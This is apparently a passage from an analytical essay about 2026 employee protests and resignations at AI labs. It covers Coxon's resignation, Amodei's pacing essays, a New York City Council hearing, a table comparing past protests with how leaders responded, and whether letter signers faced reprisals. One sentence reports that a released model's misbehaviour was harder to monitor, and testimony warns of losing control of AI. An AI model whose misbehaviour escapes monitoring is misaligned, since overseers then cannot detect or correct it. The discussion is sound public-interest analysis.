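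Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei made only a general commitment, but a chief executive who has publicly called for a slowdown gives his staff and his critics something to hold him to, so paddo's conclusion that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" is too harsh.

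It is also unclear whether Coxon's resignation prompted the essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes his change of mind to two developments, the first being how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He had already signed the July letter. On 6 September, two days before the resignation, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. The resignation may well have brought the essay forward, or made it easier for rival executives to join in, but the executives were already moving towards supporting a slowdown.

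Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, along with Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind. Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and described a start-up mindset of "move fast, break things, fix them later". This sounds harsher than his earlier remark that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. The two statements are consistent if he considers the race itself reckless, even when a company tests carefully.

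The companies sent current employees to the same hearing. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that when Council Speaker Julie Menin asked them to quantify the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she didn't know and that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as 20%. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin had also invited current employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. The Council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law. The proposal would not help someone like Coxon, who alleged no violation.

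### When leaders changed a decision

Leaders can endorse a protest, answer it with arguments, ignore it or discipline the people involved. The 2026 protests look different when compared with earlier ones at the same companies.

| Protest | How leaders responded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | Argued with critics in open sessions | Google let the contract expire |
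| OpenAI staff demanding Altman's return, 2023 | The board gave way | Altman came back within five days |
| Sit-ins at Google over a contract with Israel, April 2024 | Dismissed about 50 people | No known change |
| Google DeepMind staff against military work, May 2024 | Answered at a staff meeting | No known change |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Dean backed similar limits | OpenAI and then Google made military deals |
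| Google staff against classified work, April 2026 | No known public reply | Google made its deal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Endorsed it, and some signed | The signers had asked the companies for nothing |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Agreed with the warning, rejected a halt | Calls for a slowdown and promises to admit outside assessors |

Eight cases are too few to estimate anything, and the list would miss concerns that were resolved quietly. Even so, a leader's endorsement seems to be a poor sign that a decision will change. Leaders endorsed the requests that required the least from them. The two clear reversals, in 2018 and 2023, came when employees wanted something specific and had resigned or threatened to, which fits Hirschman's view of exit.

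The September case is the hardest to classify. Amodei's essay also called for independent auditors, and on the day it appeared Altman promised to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI has since partly kept that promise. The attack on Hugging Face had also put OpenAI under pressure to give outsiders access, so Coxon deserves only part of the credit. In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing principles for legislation and describing voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

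Companies still released models. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported both the chief executives' calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which raised concerns because its misbehaviour was harder to monitor.

### Whether signers suffered for it

No signer of either joint letter appears to have publicly reported a reprisal. This is weak evidence that none occurred. Most coverage dates from the days around publication, before a company would have had time to hold back a promotion. Someone who receives a slightly worse rating six months later may never connect it with the letter. Signers who withheld their names would also have to reveal them to complain.

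About two months after the July letter, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing". The company had endorsed the letter and gave a reason other than the letter for dismissing her. It could still have punished her for her role in the proposal, or dismissed her for something unrelated, so the dismissal doesn't settle the matter either.

Outsiders could test this better than most claims of retaliation because many signers' names are public. A researcher could follow 100 named signers for a year and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign. If 10% of those colleagues left, about ten signers would be expected to leave too, and up to 16 departures could easily be due to chance. Thirty would need another explanation, which could be retaliation, but people who sign protest letters may also be more willing to resign. The researcher would have to ask those who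 left why they did, and the comparison would still miss signers who stayed but were quietly passed over.
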